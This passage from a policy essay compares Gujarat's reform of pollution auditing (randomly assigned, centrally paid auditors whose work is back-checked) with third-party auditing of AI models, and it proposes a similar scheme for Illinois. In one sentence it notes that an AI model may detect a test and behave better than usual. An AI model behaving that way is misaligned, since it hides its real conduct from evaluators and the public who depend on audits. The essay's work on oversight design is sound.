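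Back-checkers can still repeat a sample of the test runs, score the same transcripts again, and find out whether the evaluator did the work it described. This would expose fabricated results, the AI equivalent of an invented pollution reading, but not a badly chosen test, which may be the more common failure among well-meaning evaluators.

In Gujarat, being appointed and paid was enough to get an auditor into a factory, because a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. By contrast, an AI fund could give an evaluator $50 million without getting it access to an unreleased model. Payment reforms therefore need to come with a legal duty to give evaluators access, like the one behind the EU's power to send in experts. Even with legal access, evaluators may not see normal behavior. Gujarat's factories knew the audit dates in advance and could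 run their filters on the day, and an AI model may detect a test and behave better than usual.

Honest reports also reduced pollution because the board punished the worst offenders. American officials have no comparable power to shut down a dangerous model, so a truthful report might affect a developer less than it affected a textile factory. The possible gain in honesty is also uncertain, because Gujarat's auditors were selling invented readings for less than the cost of measuring, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. But nobody had measured how many of Gujarat's audits were false until the economists sent in back-checkers.

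The Gujarat design fits compliance audits better than open-ended searches for new dangers, because two competent auditors should agree on whether a developer ran the five safety tests it promised. Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028. The state already gives auditors a legal right to the necessary records and charges developers a levy to cover its own costs. It could raise the levy to pay the auditors, assign them by lot from a qualified list, and have someone else recheck a sample of their work. It would also have to stop developers from restricting auditors' notes and copies.
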